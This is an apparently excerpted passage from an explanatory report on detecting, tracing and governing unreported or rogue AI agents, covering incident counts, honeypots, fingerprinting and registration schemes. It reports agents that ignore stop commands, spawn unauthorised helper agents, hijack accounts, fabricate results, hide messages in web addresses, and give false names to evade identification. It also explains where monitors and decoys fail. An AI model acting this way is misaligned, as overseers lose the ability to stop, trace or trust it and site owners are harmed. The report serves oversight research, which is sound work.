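If users had also become 1.6 times as likely to post what they saw, the agents' behaviour would not have changed. The tripling is an illustration, but a new kind of product could well grow that fast. The number of users may also be the wrong measure, because one person can now run more agents for longer.

An incident count is more useful when the total number of runs is also known, as in Anthropic's review of its own tests. According to IST, the company checked 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to interpret because Claude probably had no way to reach the internet in most of those runs, but Anthropic can at least compare it with the rate in next year's tests.

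The Centre's main reply to the charge that people were merely talking about AI more is that its incident count grew much faster than general discussion of scheming. Incidents per screened post rose 2.9-fold, so more discussion alone can't explain the whole rise. These figures don't show whether agents misbehaved more often per hour of use, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't claim that they do. They write that the rise may reflect a greater tendency to scheme, more use of agents, or more attention to high-quality evidence.

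On fake or exaggerated posts, they reply that they told the classifier to penalise jokes, promotions and unclear context, and to choose the lower score when in doubt, but they accept that some false reports probably remain. They compare the project to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators can't verify every card, but the reports help them spot problems worth investigating.

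The comparison is apt because the Observatory's count has the same use and the same limit. A cluster of Yellow Cards can alert regulators to a dangerous drug, but regulators can't work out the chance of a side effect without data on how many people take the drug. The Observatory's count can likewise warn of a problem, but it can't give a rate without data on how much agents are used. A single well-documented case is enough to show that behaviour known from the laboratory also occurs in ordinary use. In one reported case, a Gemini agent that could only make plans started a second agent with permission to edit files.

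### How few of the incidents concern continued running

The Centre doesn't report how many of the 698 incidents involved an agent that kept running when it should have stopped. Its table of examples by type of behaviour gives a rough idea. Three of the 26 distinct incidents in the table involve an agent that carried on after a user told it to stop. One is Yue's email agent. Another published malicious software packages and kept acting after the user told it to stop, and the third ignored repeated stop commands while signing up for an email service.

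Three more of the 26 examples are related. An agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account to continue posting. The Gemini agent started its helper, and an agent called JARVIS set up a new agent on a rented server, without asking, to share its workload. The other 20 are mostly fabricated results, ignored restrictions and unauthorised changes. The Centre chose these examples to illustrate kinds of behaviour, so 3 in 26 isn't an estimate of the share in the whole collection. But a doubling of the monthly count doesn't mean that twice as many agents are refusing to stop.

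In all three stop-command cases, the user was present and giving orders. None of the 26 examples involves an agent like the one on the laptop, running for weeks with hardly anyone checking on it. This method would miss such agents no matter how common they were.

The Observatory has asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. Companies could supply the missing denominator and might notice agents that no user is watching, but only if their monitoring works. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do.

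## Finding agents that nobody has reported

The Observatory's incident count depends on users noticing what an agent did and posting about it. If an operator has forgotten, lost or hidden an agent, nobody will post about it, and someone else has to find it from the traces it leaves.

Sourbut writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI agents have already broken into outside systems and out of test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. This is less reassuring if an escape could have gone unnoticed.

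### Where an agent leaves traces

An agent needs a model and a computer, usually needs money, and often acts on other people's systems. Each of these gives somebody a partial view of the agent.

| Place | Who can look | What they can see | What an agent with an open-weight model on private hardware shows there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The provider | Prompts, replies and the customer's account | Nothing |
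| Computing host | The cloud company | The account, the bill, processor use and network traffic | Nothing, though its internet provider sees some traffic |
| Payments | Banks and card companies, or anyone who reads a public cryptocurrency ledger | Amounts and accounts, or amounts and wallet addresses | Only what it buys or sells |
| Visited sites | The site's owner and its security company | Requests, timing, posts, typing and scrolling | As much as other agents, but from what may look like a home connection |

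The model provider can see the most of what an agent does because the scaffold sends it the agent's instructions, actions and results. The provider could easily have spotted the forgotten agent on the laptop, since its timer kept calling the model every ten minutes after the subscription ran out. But the provider has to look for such patterns, and Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests of a customer's agent. Open-weight models may have no provider, and Somani and colleagues point out that people can use and modify these models without anyone monitoring them.

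An agent that calls a commercial model needs little computing power, so it looks to a cloud company like any other small server. An agent that avoids the model provider by running its own model usually needs a GPU, which can make it easier for a cloud company to notice, unless it runs on private hardware. Even a suspicious cloud company may be unable to read the agent's code. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) considers agents whose code is encrypted and whose key nobody can find.

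A bank payment usually leads to a person, because banks have to check their customers' identities, but a cryptocurrency payment may lead only to a wallet. An agent that runs on stolen computers and buys nothing leaves no payments to trace.

The remaining place to look is the sites that agents visit. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* describes how Hugging Face reconstructed July's attack from its own logs, although the company did not know at first whose agents were responsible.

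The way a visitor types and scrolls can also help a site tell agents from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the study. The students typed much more slowly and irregularly than the agents, some of which pasted whole passages or left only a few milliseconds between keys. The agents also scrolled in sudden jumps. A classifier trained on these differences made almost no mistakes, whereas bot detection from the web security company Cloudflare caught only one of the seven agents. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

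### Decoy servers

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early attempt by Palisade to find AI agents among real attackers. Palisade set up deliberately vulnerable servers, known as honeypots, at ten internet addresses in various countries. Some of the servers had names that suggested government defence work.

Most attacks on such servers come from simple scripts, which run fixed commands regardless of the replies. Reworr and Volkov therefore hid instructions in the text that the servers displayed. One instruction was to enter a command containing the name of the first US president. A simple script can't follow such an instruction, and a person needs several seconds to read it and type an answer. Palisade's own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, so a visitor that follows the instruction quickly is probably an AI agent.

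In about three months to January 2025, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts. Eight of these, about one in a million, came from possible AI agents. All eight had followed the hidden instructions, but one often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person.

By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and 3 confirmed agents (those that had passed both tests). The rate of possible agents had fallen slightly, to 0.84 per million interactions, in a year when agents became much more capable. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

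Both tests probably became less sensitive, so the low rate doesn't show that attackers were avoiding agents. Developers increasingly train models to reject instructions hidden in the material they read, and an agent that ignores the hidden text looks like a script. A model that reasons at length before each command might reply as slowly as a person.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) replace the hidden instructions with requirements the visitor must meet to get what it wants. A decoy might release a password only after the visitor writes a short record of a planned change. Models word and organise such records differently, which helps the researchers identify the model that wrote one. Two of the decoys also require the visitor to name its model. Using both the writing and the stated name, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs.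 With a separate decoy, they identified the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs, using features such as how long each scaffold lets a command run.

When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, which made the stated name almost useless for identifying the model. Writing style still identified the right model in 77% of those runs, compared with 81% without that instruction. But that test used only six models and one kind of task. Across all 15 models, writing style alone identified the right model in 36% to 54% of runs. These laboratory results don't show how many real attackers are agents.

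Investigators have also recognised agents in individual attacks. According to the *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, an unsigned website, the security company Sysdig attributed an intrusion in May 2026 to an AI agent. The commands reused values from earlier output and adapted to the target, which a fixed script would not do. The *Tracker* does not present this as evidence that the agent acted independently. A person may have been directing it throughout, and neither a decoy nor a server log would necessarily show that.

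### Ten agents in ten million sessions

Even a very accurate detector can be almost useless if agents are rare. Suppose a website has 10 million sessions and 10 of them are agents. A detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all, which is most of a working year. A detector that caught every agent would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the 9,999,990 sessions without one.

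For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one session in a million. Investigators could reach that rate by adding a second test with the same error rates and investigating only the sessions that both tests flag, which would leave about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both flag people who paste their text, for example, the second test removes few of the false alarms.

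Laboratory studies are usually too small to establish error rates this low. The classifier built by Wang and colleagues made no mistakes on its test data when it used all the available features, but that data included only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546 they had collected. No errors in 109 sessions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.7%, which would mean 270,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

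The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from Palisade's first result. If its hidden-instruction test wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, eight million attempts would produce about eight detections even if no agent had visited. The three visitors that also passed the timing test are better evidence, but three is a small number to estimate from.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

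A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found an agent that was there. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that an unreported agent is running somewhere, and their decoys would have a 5% chance of catching it. If they catch nothing, the probability that the agent exists falls only to:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

If the decoys had a 90% chance of catching the agent, the probability would fall to 9%. Nobody knows this chance for any existing search, but it was probably low for Palisade's decoys, because they covered only ten addresses and one kind of service and could attract only agents that try to break into servers. The forgotten agent on the laptop, which spent its time posting on a forum, would not have visited them.

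Agents can also recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt described the signs of a decoy, and in 19% without that description. They point out that every decoy becomes less effective as knowledge of it spreads, so they use AI agents to design and test new ones.

People can see an agent's work without recognising it. The moderator of the German wiki mistook the agents' messages for spam, and outside researchers did not identify them as the work of AI agents until nearly three months later.

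### How volunteers traced the wiki agents

After the researchers published those messages, other people knew what to search for. Within hours, Axios reports, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had used an AI agent to find more sites by searching for the wiki agents' odd names and the phrases they often used. Others looked for identical strings of data, or for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. They traced some of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026).

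One investigator counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and the group that had first reported the wiki counted 23. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim. Most of the finds were small. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a high school teacher's chemistry wiki had close to 30 edits by agents. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times, and a public statistics page recorded the database queries in those requests.

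Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes about 1,000 further messages that agents wrote into long web addresses. The services that displayed these messages did not store them. Zenity, a security company, could read them only because search engines that record links between websites had saved the addresses. Zenity suspects that agents first posted the links on other message boards, which nobody has found.

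Zenity attributes most of the messages to the same group of agents because the tasks and naming habits match. It is less sure about roughly a third of the messages, which concern subjects that the original report doesn't mention, such as the result of a South African cycle race. A few dozen others are tests that contain nothing that could identify the sender.

All these searches started from a known case, so they are good at finding more of the same activity but would miss agents with different tasks and habits. Sydney Von Arx, whose group found the wiki messages, said, "We have no idea how much is out there." The volunteers also could not see who was running the agents; only the provider's or host's records could show that. OpenAI told Satter and Seetharaman that its own review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but it did not directly answer questions about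 the number of sites.

### Identifiers, registration and reporting

Agents would be easier to trace if they identified themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identifiers that would link an agent's activity across sites and connect that agent to any others it creates. Someone who found an agent causing harm could then act against that particular agent. The Web Bot Auth standard already lets agents sign their web requests cryptographically, which makes an identity hard to fake. But signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues note that some agents don't identify themselves.

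Other proposals would make registration a legal matter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-tier scheme from the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record the agent's function, responsible deployer, permitted data and degree of autonomy, and would offer the deployer legal protections as an incentive to register. The EU's AI Act requires registration for some high-risk AI systems, but the United States had no federal law on AI identity as of April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

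Registration could miss agents whose operators want to hide them. To address this, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to register, and requiring businesses to check their credentials, much as banks check their customers. Unregistered agents could then lose access to legitimate financial services. This might work well against an agent that needs a bank account, but poorly against one that steals its computing power.

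The scheme also adds no new checks for people acting for themselves, so an unregistered agent could pose as a person. The business would then have to pick it out from among its human customers, which brings back the problem of false alarms. The business could prevent this by making every customer prove that they are human, but everyone would lose some privacy.

Registration has its own privacy problem because it creates a record of whose agent did what. Under the scheme in *How to Count AIs*, investigators could learn who is behind an agent, but businesses dealing with the agent ordinarily would not. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a cryptographic check that confirms a real person is behind an agent without revealing who.

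*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a national identity system for agents in China that splits identifying information between two agencies, so that neither can identify a user alone. The paper acknowledges that this protects users from businesses, but not from a state that compels both agencies to cooperate. It concludes that such a system is acceptable only in countries that credibly limit the power of whoever can trace users. Identifiers also create a security risk, because attackers could steal them or use them to target particular people's agents.

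Even without a system of identifiers, AI companies could report what their agents do. In September, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and deployment, and Nolan reports that some experts want the law to require such disclosure. Prompt reporting would have helped with the wiki, since OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the activity weeks before the public did. But a company can't report agents it hasn't noticed, and when an agent runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no company receives its calls.

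### Agents with no traceable owner

Somebody who finds an agent may not be able to work out who owns it. Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappears, the newsletter can keep running, but nobody pays tax on its income or compensates anyone it harms. An agent could have no identifiable owner because its owner lost track of it, another agent created it without recording where it came from, or its creator deliberately made it untraceable.

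When someone can trace an agent to its creator, Fagan thinks the creator should own it, along with any agents it creates, much as the owner of a cow owns the calf. A developer who released an agent and kept no keys would presumably still be responsible under this rule. For untraceable agents, Fagan proposes different rules depending on where the agent runs:

- **On a private server,** the server's owner gets the agent. They can switch the machine off even if the agent's code is encrypted.
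- **In the cloud,** the agent belongs to the first person to take custody of it by gaining decrypted access. Fagan would not automatically give it to the cloud company, which doesn't control the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to put it to use.

Capturing an agent may cost more than the agent is worth, especially if it is harmful. In that case, Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer a bounty to whoever captures or eliminates it first. Fagan argues that making the government the default owner would not help, because the government would have no control until somebody secured the agent. Default ownership would also discourage competitors, leaving the government little reason to hurry.

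The custody rule conflicts with current computer-crime law, as Fagan acknowledges, because breaking into someone's cloud account is illegal. The law could make an exception for ownerless agents, but people would then break into accounts because they suspected an agent had no owner. If ownerless agents are rare, most of the suspected agents would turn out to have owners.

The custody rule works best for an agent that exists in one place. If an agent has copied itself, capturing one copy leaves the others running, and a bounty for each copy could reward people for letting the agent spread, or for releasing one in order to capture it. The private-server rule also has an odd result for a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, since each victim would become the owner of the copy that infected their machine. It makes sense to give victims the right to shut that copy down, but not to make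 them liable for what it did.

A bounty hunter also has to find the agent first, and Verma argued for IST in December 2026 that detection has fallen behind. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but people can't contain or control agents they can't detect. Better containment at AI companies should let fewer agents escape from tests, but it won't help anyone find an agent that has already escaped or one that somebody starts on a home computer.
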